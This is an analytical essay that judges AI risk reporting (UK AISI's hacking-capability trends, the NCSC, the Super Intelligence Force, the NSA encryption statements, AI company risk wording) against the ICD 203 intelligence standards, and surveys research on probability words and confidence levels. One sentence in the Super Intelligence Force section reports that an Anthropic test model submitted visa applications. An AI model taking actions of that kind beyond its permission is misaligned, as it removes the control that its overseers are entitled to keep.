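UK AISI has changed one of its most important estimates several times within a few months, so the estimate is a good test of ICD 203's standard on changed judgments. It measures how quickly the length of hacking tasks that models can complete without help is doubling, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. If models can complete one-hour tasks today and two-hour tasks six months from now, the doubling time is six months.

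UK AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and, internally, at 4.7 months in February 2026. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives both figures and reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" both trends.

The revision may look small, but it makes a large difference over two years. In that time, the length of tasks that models can handle grows eightfold if it doubles every 8 months, and about 34-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. If the shorter doubling time is correct, a government that planned its defenses around the longer one would face models able to handle tasks about four times as long as it had expected.

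The institute did well by the standards of ICD 203. It gave the old estimate alongside the new one, named the two models that had broken the trend, and wrote that it was "unclear whether this represents a new, faster trend". Readers of the Trends Report, which contained the 8-month figure, could see that the figure was out of date and roughly why.

The drop in the estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 is harder to interpret. UK AISI calls it an acceleration, meaning that the models had begun to improve faster. But the 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024, and the choice of starting date can change such an estimate a great deal. If task length doubled every 12 months for two years and then every 4.7 months for one year, an analyst who averaged all three years would get a doubling time of 7.9 months, while one who looked only at the last year would get 4.7. Analysts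 can rule out the starting date as the explanation by calculating the old and new estimates over the same period and publishing them together.

Under ICD 203, the institute would also have to name indicators that could show which explanation is right. Two models above the line could mark a new trend or just be unusually good. If the next few models fell near the 4.7-month line, the second explanation would be more likely. The institute could have published an indicator like that in May, and readers could have checked it by the end of the year.

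In July UK AISI revised another estimate just as openly. It tested an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and found it 4 to 7 months behind the best models at hacking. The institute noted that this was narrower than the 6-to-10-month gap it had measured for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

The range "4 to 7 months" seems to combine results from two kinds of test rather than give a margin of error. The model matched one released in February 2026 on short tasks, which seems to be the source of the 4-month figure, and one released in November 2025 on long simulated attacks, which seems to be the source of the 7-month figure. The 7-month figure is therefore the right one for someone worried about long, unaided attacks, and the 4-month figure for someone worried about individual hacking skills.

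### Three publications and the nine standards

The table compares three sets of publications with the nine tradecraft standards: UK AISI's reporting on trends (the Trends Report and its 2026 updates on hacking), the NCSC's assessment, and the International AI Safety Report. The marks are this report's own, as ODNI's graders have not evaluated any of the three. Their authors never agreed to follow ICD 203.

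| Tradecraft standard | UK AISI | NCSC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | **Met:** names the models and describes the set of tasks as "narrow" | **Partly met:** cites classified and public sources in general, but does not link them to particular judgments | **Met:** cites published research, including work by the OECD |
| Uncertainty | **Partly met:** "It is unclear whether this represents a new, faster trend", with no probability | **Partly met:** "realistic possibility" and other fixed terms, with no confidence levels | **Partly met:** describes gaps in the evidence, but relies on words such as "could" |
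| Evidence, assumption and judgment | **Met:** lists what "this evidence does not tell us" | **Met:** states that one judgment assumes defenses do not improve | **Partly met:** separates findings from gaps, but leaves many assumptions to the cited studies |
| Alternatives | **Partly met:** raises two readings of the latest models without weighing them | **Missing:** describes one expected course up to 2027 | **Met:** four scenarios for 2030 |
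| Relevance to the reader | **Met:** discusses "what a narrowing gap means for cyber defence" | **Met:** explains why organizations need to keep pace with AI | **Met:** explains the difficulties each risk poses for policymakers |
| Argument | **Met:** begins with the finding that task length doubles "every few months" | **Met:** begins with its key judgments | **Met:** begins with a summary of its findings |
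| Changed judgments | **Met:** 8 months, then 4.7, then two models above both trends | **Partly met:** builds on an assessment from 2024 without listing what changed | **Met:** attributes recent advances to new training methods more than to larger models |
| Accuracy | **Partly met:** measures past growth but does not forecast when models will reach a given ability | **Met:** fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027 | **Partly met:** dates its scenarios but treats them all as plausible |
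| Visual information | **Met:** charts models' scores against those of human experts | **Partly met:** shows the probability scale as a graphic, but not the threat | **Met:** charts trends in capabilities |

Another reader could reasonably change several of these marks. A strict reader, for example, might lower UK AISI's mark for changed judgments because of the starting-date problem. The marks also show only whether something is present, the same weakness van Gelder found in ODNI's own scale.

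Still, none of the three fully meets the standard on uncertainty, and each falls short differently. The NCSC gives probabilities but says little about the evidence behind them, while UK AISI describes its evidence in detail but avoids probabilities. An official who wanted to know how likely an automated attack was, and what evidence supported that estimate, would have to read both and combine them without help.

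UK AISI's reluctance to forecast is understandable, because its staff are scientists reporting experiments. It wrote that its evidence did not show how fast progress would be in future, when models would reach particular thresholds, or how they would perform against well-defended companies. The Zero Energy test in December was partly an attempt to find out the last of these. But under ICD 203, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. An official who has to set a budget for 2028 needs a forecast and, without one from the institute, will probably extend the line on its chart. The people who ran the tests could make a better forecast, or at least explain why the trend might change.

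### The Super Intelligence Force and the advisers' study

The most prominent American report on AI risk is still to come. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of it. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

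Clayton's three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing The Wall Street Journal, lists Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles as members. The outside participants include former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and investor David Sacks, who previously advised Trump on AI.

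The force's own report must assess the risks of AI and what responsibility the federal government should have for it, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120-day period (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The period therefore ends on 12 February 2027, though the charter allows an extension.

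At the same meeting the force agreed to commission a separate study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts and executives. The study is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, which draws on the White House's account of the meeting, gives no deadline for the study.

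Having two reports could be useful because the advisers could assess the risks and the force could then decide how the government should respond, much as intelligence analysts leave policy to the officials they serve. But the two groups overlap, because Sacks co-chairs the advisers' council. The force has also settled some policy questions before receiving the study. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that it would leave industry mainly responsible for managing the risks, and Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, describes it as concentrating on using existing law.

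Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high," according to Hindustan Times, and added that being first would make the other risks easier to deal with. ICD 203 would require an analyst to treat this as a judgment, support it with evidence and consider the alternative, that a race to be first leaves companies less time to make their models safe.

Neither the White House nor the press accounts of the charter and the first meeting mention an analytic standard for either report. ICD 203 does not seem to apply automatically, even though Clayton's office issues it. The directive covers intelligence agencies' analytic products, but the force is a White House body with members from across the government, and the advisers' council is not an intelligence agency either. If the force asked the National Intelligence Council for an estimate on AI, that estimate would have to follow the directive.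 The closest alternative may be Trump's May 2025 executive order on "gold standard science", which directs federal agencies to communicate error and uncertainty and to be skeptical of their own assumptions. But it has no fixed probability terms, and nobody appears to have said that it governs the advisers' study.

Neither report seems to have come out by early December. The force has mainly worked on how companies should behave. In October its leaders warned AI companies against reporting incidents late, and its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is building a system for companies to report breaches and other problems to the government. In November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super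 Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

On 3 December members of the force met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The audits could give the force evidence for its report, but the report is due within two weeks of the January deadline.

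### Two American statements on encryption

The day before that meeting, American agencies published two seemingly contradictory statements about the same risk. AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. In a joint statement, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate statement, the NSA wrote that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

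ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* reported this as a disagreement between the government and its own agency. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the two statements were "answering different questions". In his view, the joint statement was about whether anyone could break well-built encryption today, while the NSA was thinking of adversaries who store encrypted messages now to read them years later. He is probably right, and both statements advised organizations to upgrade, but readers should not have needed an outside expert to explain the difference.

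The wording caused much of the trouble. A threat that is immediate but affects few systems is not "immediate and widespread", and neither is one that affects every system in ten years, so the joint statement would be true in either case. "Significant" could refer to the likelihood of an attack or to the damage it would do. Analysts following ICD 203 might have written something like this, with whatever probabilities their evidence supported:

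> It is very unlikely that anyone will use these discoveries to read properly encrypted messages before 2028. Foreign governments are almost certainly storing such messages now, and will likely be able to read some of them by 2040.

The agencies also gave readers little idea of the evidence. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research on a possible weakness in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic wrote that the work had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in the method. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the agencies had this research in mind. The NSA referred to "companies" in the plural, and its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. The agency told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several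 older encryption methods, without saying that anyone had broken or weakened them.

Secrecy may explain some of this, since publishing a new attack would help attackers. But a source descriptor can convey the quality of evidence without revealing its content. The agencies could have said how many discoveries there were, whether independent cryptographers had checked them, and whether they affected old methods, new ones or both.

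They did disclose that they had reached the joint assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", which had made the discoveries. The companies know the work best, but they also have an interest in avoiding a panic about what their models can do. At the 3 December meeting, members of the force and the companies together "reiterated the government's assessment" that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to the White House statement CNA quotes. CNA's summary of that statement does not mention the NSA's other judgment.

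## Fixed words for probability

Readers of the two encryption statements had to guess what odds the agencies had in mind. American officials had the same problem in 1951, when the intelligence agencies assessed whether the Soviet Union's allies would attack Yugoslavia that year. The agencies concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that reviewed such estimates, recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what the phrase meant. Kent said he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

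Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what probability they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had only seemed to agree on the earlier ones.

With his colleague Max Foster, a lawyer, he tried to fix the vocabulary. They first listed eleven phrases and gave each its own odds, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They then started from the numbers and settled on five grades:

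- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points;
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12;
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10;
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10;
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5.

Sherman Kent's "Words of Estimative Probability" reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Analysts were to use the word without an adjective, which would have ruled out "serious possibility".

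Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought such definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too, and would miss the distinctions that the "mathematicians" had worked hard to make. Kent admitted this and gave up on an agreed vocabulary. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark's survey from the same year, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms, which suggests that some words needed fixed definitions more than others.

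### The 1976 trial of percentages

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) later printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates, and in January 1976 it began a trial of percentages. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the trial to complaints from Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, about vague phrases such as "it is believed". Two of the agency's directors, Daniel Graham and Samuel Wilson, shared his frustration. Wilson wondered why his analysts could not give percentages when weather forecasters did.

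In selected reports, analysts gave a percentage for the probability that a judgment was right and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. The agency then asked 750 readers for their opinions, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July 1976 the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to every major judgment in its short notices. The survey was weak evidence because five out of six readers did not answer it, and because the agency asked whether readers found the percentages useful but did not test whether they understood them.

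The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no document that explains why it ended, but he thinks the departure of its supporters was among the main reasons. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. There was also little demand from readers. The 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed for an April 1977 study seemed satisfied with words such as "probably", though they admitted that the words did not mean the same thing to everyone.

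Some analysts had worried that percentages would make a hunch look like a measurement. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the notices, told Marchio that analysts had too little training and that the agency did not consistently track whether their judgments proved accurate. The trial shows that an agency can publish percentages for several years without upsetting its readers, but without a consistent record of accuracy, nobody could check whether those percentages were well calibrated.

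The agencies returned to the problem after the Iraq estimate. From 2005, the National Intelligence Council's estimates included a page that ranked the main terms from "remote" to "almost certainly" without giving numbers. ODNI drafted a standard in 2007 and 2008 but never approved it. The 2015 version of ICD 203 added numbers.

### Three official scales

The table compares the ICD 203 scale with two others. British intelligence agencies and many other government departments use the "probability yardstick". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses its own terms.

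| ICD 203 | UK government | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | remote chance: 0–5% | exceptionally unlikely: 0–1%; extremely unlikely: 0–5% |
| very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | highly unlikely: 10–20% | very unlikely: 0–10% |
| unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | unlikely: 25–35% | unlikely: 0–33% |
| roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | realistic possibility: 40–50% | about as likely as not: 33–66% |
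| likely, or probable: 55–80% | likely, or probable: 55–75% | more likely than not: above 50%; likely: 66–100% |
| very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | highly likely: 80–90% | very likely: 90–100% |
| almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | almost certain: 95–100% | extremely likely: 95–100%; virtually certain: 99–100% |

ODNI gives analysts two sets of terms and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets in one product. Analysts who do mix them must add a note saying that the paired terms mean the same thing.

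A 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. An 85% chance is "very likely" under ICD 203 but falls below the IPCC's 90% threshold for that term. The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who believes the chance is 37% has no term for it. The IPCC's ranges overlap, and its "likely" formally extends to 100%.

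The meanings of these words have changed even within one country. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) reproduces an older scale from Britain's Defence Intelligence, on which "unlikely" meant 15–20% and "realistic possibility" meant 25–50%. Someone comparing an old assessment with a new one could mistake a change in definitions for a change in judgment.

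In 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre called fully automated advanced cyberattacks "unlikely" before 2027, which on the British scale means a chance of 25–35%. With a chance that high, a government would be unwise to plan as if such attacks could not happen. Kent had warned that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that readers will probably take "unlikely" more negatively than the writer intends.

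### Whether readers follow a published scale

Defining probability words helps only if readers use the definitions. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested this in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) with the ICD 203 scale and 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each participant read eight sentences from American intelligence reports, containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and then gave lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers had in mind.

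The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One saw only the words, and another had a link to the full scale. A third could see a term's percentage range by moving the mouse over it, and the fourth saw the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
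| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link did little because people rarely used it. Only 47% of that group opened the scale, although the instructions mentioned it, and those who did opened it for an average of two sentences out of eight. A glossary at the back of a government report would probably help no more.

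"Unlikely" was the most problematic term. When participants read it in a sentence, their best estimates averaged 29%, below the middle of the official range. They also disagreed with one another more about "unlikely" than about "likely". This is a problem for risk assessment because the most important events are usually unlikely.

The overlap figures somewhat understate how well readers' interpretations agreed with the official ranges. Wintle and colleagues divided the overlap between two ranges by the total span they covered, so a reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 10–15% would score only 33%, even though that range is entirely within the official 5–20%. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that using a measure that didn't penalize narrower ranges raised the scores but left the effect of the format unchanged.

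Mandel and Irwin also ran their own experiment with 1,202 people in the United States and Canada. They used NATO's five-term scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. Participants read an invented forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. One group saw the probability as a term, one as a numerical range and one as both. Everyone had seen the full scale beforehand except some people in the term-only group who had seen only the list of terms.

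Among people who had seen the full scale, about 40% of those given words made a best estimate inside the official range, compared with 69% of those given the range, whether or not they also saw the word. People who saw only words also had trouble telling a high chance from a low one. Their median estimates for both "likely" and "unlikely" were close to 50%. Nearly a quarter answered exactly 50%, perhaps because they did not know what else to say.

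This was partly a test of copying, since the numerical groups could see the answer on the screen. Surprisingly, about three in ten participants in those groups still gave a best estimate outside the range they had just read. Bracketed ranges therefore reduce misunderstanding considerably but don't eliminate it.

An agency could instead change the definitions to fit how people already use the words. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well different percentages matched each of eight terms, and built a scale from the answers. When they tested it on 27 British analysts, the analysts' interpretations fell inside the new scale's ranges 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the older British one. In a similar exercise with the IPCC's terms, readers in Britain and Australia gave estimates inside the official ranges only about a quarter of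 the time, even though they could consult the official table. Their estimates fell inside the ranges of scales built from an American sample's answers between 40% and 50% of the time.

The samples of analysts were small. The fitted scale also makes small chances even harder to tell apart, because it has to give its lowest terms wide ranges to follow how analysts use them. On average, the Canadian analysts matched "remote chance" to 23%, higher than their 19% for "very unlikely", though a few very high answers probably pulled up both averages.

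### What rounding costs

These experiments all measure clarity. Fixed terms also affect accuracy, because a writer with only seven terms must discard part of what they know.

The Brier score makes it possible to calculate the loss. Let *q* be the true chance of an event and *p* the probability the reader takes from the report. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

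The first term on the right, *q*(1 − *q*), comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can remove it. The second term is the penalty for using the wrong number.

Suppose an analyst knows that the true chance of an event is 44%. Under ICD 203 the analyst writes "unlikely", and a reader who knows the scale takes the middle of the range, 32.5%. The expected score worsens from 0.246 to 0.260, a difference of (0.44 − 0.325)², or about 0.013. Had the chance been 46%, the analyst would have written "roughly even chance" and the reader would have understood 50%, so a two-point change in the analyst's estimate would have moved the reader's by 17.5 points.

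That example is near the edge of the range, where the loss is largest. If true chances are spread evenly between 20% and 45%, the average loss is about 0.005. The two analysts in the earlier example, only one of whom could tell more likely events from less likely ones, differed by 0.09. An agency whose analysts cannot make that distinction will therefore gain very little from finer numbers.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether replacing numerical forecasts with fixed phrases loses useful information. They took forecasts that participants in a large tournament on world politics had given as numbers, and rounded them to the steps that common phrases allow, including the terms recommended to intelligence analysts. Across 888,328 forecasts, they found that rounding consistently reduced accuracy, so the finer distinctions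 had contained real information.

The researchers compared the same forecasts before and after rounding, so they could be sure that the rounding caused the loss. They did not test whether having to write a number instead of a word makes an analyst think more carefully. Tournament questions also have clear answers and deadlines, and an analyst working on a vaguer question may have less precision to lose.

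The study also bears on a proposal to simplify the American scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst writes that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote and edited used the ICD 203 framework. He proposes replacing the seven bands with four, which he argues would be more usable and more accurate. Analysts might well use a simpler scale more often. Wider bands would also make it easier to be right, but only because each judgment would be less precise.

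### Objections to numbers

The oldest objection to numerical probabilities is false precision. A reader who sees "70%" may assume it was calculated when it was only an experienced person's opinion. But an American analyst who writes "likely" is already committed to 55–80%, which is also a numerical claim. An analyst who can't narrow the chance further can write the range and describe the quality of the evidence separately. Barbara Mellers, one of Friedman's co-authors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that false precision can be a real concern. In geopolitical forecasting, though, she and her colleagues found that information was lost when forecasts were put into words or broad categories, and that the loss fell on the most accurate forecasters.

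Between 2004 and 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit combined words with numbers as a compromise, according to Wintle and colleagues. Its analysts wrote judgments such as "very unlikely (1/10)", using tenths partly because percentages looked too scientific. The analysts resisted at first but got used to it, and the manager who ran the trial thought the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgments.

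*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that national security professionals who received numerical forecasts were generally less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This counts against another objection to numbers, that officials will treat a forecast as firmer than it is. But using numbers did make people more overconfident when they produced the estimates themselves, and the effect was largest among the weakest forecasters. This is a good reason to train analysts and show them their scores before relying on their percentages.

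Stating a probability as a number rather than in words may help or hurt a forecaster's credibility, depending on the forecast and the outcome. Earlier research suggested that when an event judged unlikely happens anyway, analysts keep more credibility if they gave a number. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found the same, but it also found that analysts who used words were more credible when the unlikely event did not happen. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

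In the same experiments, words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. An analyst could describe a 20% chance of failure as "there is some chance that the safeguards will fail", which sounds like advice to act, or as "it is doubtful that the safeguards will fail", which sounds like advice to relax. ICD 203 forbids analysts to shape an assessment to suit a policy, and using a number makes it harder to do so by accident.

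*Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) concludes that intelligence agencies should reconsider their reliance on words to express probability. Dhami and Mandel accept that numbers are harder to produce and that some readers handle them badly, but argue that training can reduce both problems, whereas the ambiguity of words is inherent. The experiments mostly support their view that numbers are clearer. The case that numbers improve accuracy rests mainly on the tournament forecasts.

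### Chances below 1%

The lowest probability range in ICD 203 is 1–5%, so no term fits a catastrophe that an analyst believes has a 0.1% chance of happening. The nearest term is "almost no chance", and a reader who applies the scale will overestimate the probability by a factor of 10 to 50.

The effect on a budget could be large. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance gives an expected loss of $1 billion, while a 3% chance gives $30 billion. Readers may also err in the other direction. An official who ignores a risk because it is described as "almost no chance" will treat a 4% chance of disaster the same as a 0.1% chance.

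This problem barely affects the Brier score. Reading 0.1% as 3% adds only 0.0008 to the expected score, about a sixteenth of the loss in the 44% example. The logarithmic score, another common measure, is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes the two errors about equally. An agency that judged its vocabulary by Brier scores alone could conclude that the bottom of the scale was fine.

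The other scales are only slightly better. The British "remote chance" starts at zero, so it includes 1 in 1,000, but it also includes 1 in 20. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers everything below 1%, so the same term applies to 1 in 200 and 1 in a million. This hardly matters for most intelligence questions, because analysts rarely have the evidence to tell such chances apart. But people who worry about AI catastrophes often argue about whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and a government might reasonably accept the smaller risk but not the larger one. Friedman told the museum that the gains from precise forecasts were especially large for very rare events.

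### How AI companies word their risks

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. On 1 September it classified the model as Critical.

American intelligence estimates have defined the same phrase. According to the explanatory page that Marchio reproduces, "we cannot rule out" is used only for an unlikely or remote event whose consequences would be serious enough to mention. An official who knew this definition would have thought in August that Astra would probably stay below the Critical level, but less than a month later the company decided that Astra had reached it.

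OpenAI may instead have meant that its tests so far could not rule out the possibility. That describes the evidence and is compatible with a chance of 2% or of 90%. It can be a sensible reason for precautions, since a company that waits until it is sure may wait too long. The same page has a different word, "might", for cases where analysts cannot assess the likelihood, usually because information is missing or fragmentary. OpenAI's readers could not tell which of the two meanings it intended. OpenAI could have made this clear with a sentence such as "we think there is a 40–70% chance that further tests will place the model at Critical", if its staff held such a view.

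Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, used the ratings "very low" and "low" for risks in July and September 2026. Neither term is on any of the three official scales. A 1983 American estimate on the Soviet space program used "very low" to mean a chance of less than 10%. Few people would call a 9% chance of a catastrophe very low, and an aircraft or nuclear reactor engineer might expect the phrase to mean less than one in a million.

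The word "risk" is also ambiguous because it usually combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A low risk could be a fairly likely nuisance or a very unlikely disaster. The rating alone also doesn't show whether it covers one year or the whole time the model is in use. A reader who sees "very low" for one model and "low" for another can tell which the company considers more dangerous, but not whether the difference is a factor of two or a hundred.

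In 2024 a contributor to an online forum for AI alignment researchers proposed that the field adopt the IPCC's terms, especially in writing for the public. The contributor argued that much public disagreement about AI risk, like that about climate change, comes from honest confusion, and that climate scientists had refined their terms over thirty years of controversy. The contributor also recognized the main weakness, that AI researchers sometimes discuss chances more extreme than the terms can distinguish, and suggested giving numbers in those cases.

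Shared terms would be better than none, but the IPCC's long use of its terms does not show that they work. They performed badly in the experiments that Ho and colleagues describe, and their overlapping ranges make them harder to learn than the ICD 203 terms. One reader of the proposal suggested putting the number in brackets after each use of a term. Judging by Wintle and colleagues' results, this would help more than the choice of scale.

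### A scale that reaches small probabilities

An AI institute could keep the American terms where they work and switch to numbers below 1%. The lower half of such a scale might look like this:

| Chance within a stated period | How to write it |
|---|---|
| 20–45% | unlikely (20–45%) |
| 5–20% | very unlikely (5–20%) |
| 1–5% | remote chance (1–5%) |
| 0.1–1% | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| 0.01–0.1% | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
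| below 0.01% | less than 1 in 10,000 |

The bottom three rows have no terms because new ones would probably not work. Analysts in Ho's study already failed to distinguish "remote chance" from "very unlikely", and Mandel and Irwin found no benefit from adding a word to a range. For chances above 99%, the institute could give the chance that the event will not happen. Where the evidence supports a narrower range or a single figure, the writer should put that in the brackets instead.

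The two rows between 0.01% and 1% each cover a factor of ten, so a reader who takes a middle value of about 1 in 300 or 1 in 3,000 will be wrong by a factor of little more than three at worst. Someone who really cannot tell whether a chance is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 should write both figures, which is more informative than "cannot rule out". The statement also needs an event and a date. For example:

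> We estimate a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 that, by the end of 2028, someone will use this model to carry out a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people.

Analysts may not be able to estimate such a small chance, because they have little experience of events this rare. Checking their forecasts directly would also take a very long time. An institute would need about 300 separate forecasts of such events, with none of the events occurring, before it could say with 95% confidence that they happen less than 1% of the time.

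The institute can do better by estimating the chance of each step that would lead to the event. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a capable group attempts an attack by the date, a 10% chance that the group uses the model if it does, and a 20% chance that the attack then succeeds. The product is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Multiplication can compound mistakes. If each of the three figures should have been twice as high, the real chance would be eight times as high, or 0.8%. But all three are large enough for people to discuss sensibly, and readers who disagree with the result can identify the step they dispute. The institute can also test some of the steps, for instance by measuring how often people with relevant training complete a harmless version of the task with the model's help.

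## Confidence levels

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss because it is balanced. A coin made by a stranger, who may have weighted it towards heads or towards tails, also has a 50% chance, because nobody has a reason to expect one side more than the other. Someone who must bet on a single toss should treat the two coins the same.

The difference appears when people can toss the coins before betting. Suppose each lands heads eight times in ten. The fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads. Someone who initially thought every degree of bias equally likely should now put the chance for the stranger's coin at 75%. (The rule adds one to the number of heads and two to the number of tosses, which gives 9/12.) Practice tosses are therefore worth paying for only with the stranger's coin. A confidence level is supposed to indicate which of the two coins an estimate resembles.

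### How US estimates define the levels

The National Intelligence Council prints its definitions in a box in its products. In the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program, they came to roughly this:

- **High confidence:** the judgment rests on high-quality information, or the nature of the issue makes a solid judgment possible. It may still be wrong.
- **Moderate confidence:** the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating.
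- **Low confidence:** the information is questionable, or too fragmentary or poorly corroborated for solid conclusions, or the analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

An analyst can assign "high" confidence because the information is good or because the question is easy, and the reader cannot tell which. "Moderate" mostly means not good enough for "high". ICD 203, the ODNI directive on analytic standards, doesn't define the levels. It lists only what an analyst's confidence may rest on, such as the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic.

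The directive bars analysts from combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. If they write "we have moderate confidence that the government is unlikely to fall this year", some readers will think "moderate" describes how likely the government is to fall. Analysts would instead write, "The government is unlikely to fall this year. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because our two best sources agree but neither has access to the army."

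### The National Intelligence University's criticisms

The rule began as guidance that Robert Cardillo, a deputy director at ODNI, issued in 2013 after senior readers complained that confidence statements confused them. It became part of ICD 203 in 2015, but the confusion continued, according to the National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024. The paper's information dates from April 2019, so later guidance may have fixed some of the problems it describes.

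The researchers found that most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed about how to choose between them. Every agency put the quality of the sources first, and some also considered how many assumptions the analysts made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. The same evidence could therefore be rated "moderate" at one agency and "low" at another. New or revised instructions kept appearing as late as December 2018, which the researchers took as a sign that the agencies were still unsure how to use the levels.

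Analysts also had trouble distinguishing confidence from probability, since good evidence matters to both. As early as 1984, an intelligence committee produced a "Confidence Level Table" that actually matched probability terms with percentages. Decades later, one analyst suggested in an internal discussion that the agencies were trying to put "concepts that require at least two scales" on one scale.

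Most products seemed to be rated "moderate". The researchers give no count, but if they are right, readers learn very little from the rating. It is also the safest choice for an analyst, who risks blame if a "high" confidence judgment proves wrong and risks being asked why the agency published a "low" confidence one.

The paper offers four options: the agencies could reinforce the levels with a single set of definitions, refine the idea behind them, replace them, or do nothing. The first would be the easiest, but the researchers suspected that the underlying idea was at fault, in which case better instructions would not be enough. They wanted any new guidance to be tested in a trial that allowed for the possibility that it would fail. They also called for more research on whether confidence levels are useful at all.

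### Low confidence and the origin of COVID-19

The agencies' disagreement about COVID-19 shows how much one confidence label can leave out. In August 2021 ODNI published a summary in which four agencies and the National Intelligence Council assessed "with low confidence" that the first infection "was most likely caused by natural exposure" to an infected animal. That sentence combines a confidence level with a likelihood, which ICD 203 had forbidden six years earlier. The FBI had moderate confidence that the first infection resulted from a laboratory-associated incident, as CBS News reported.

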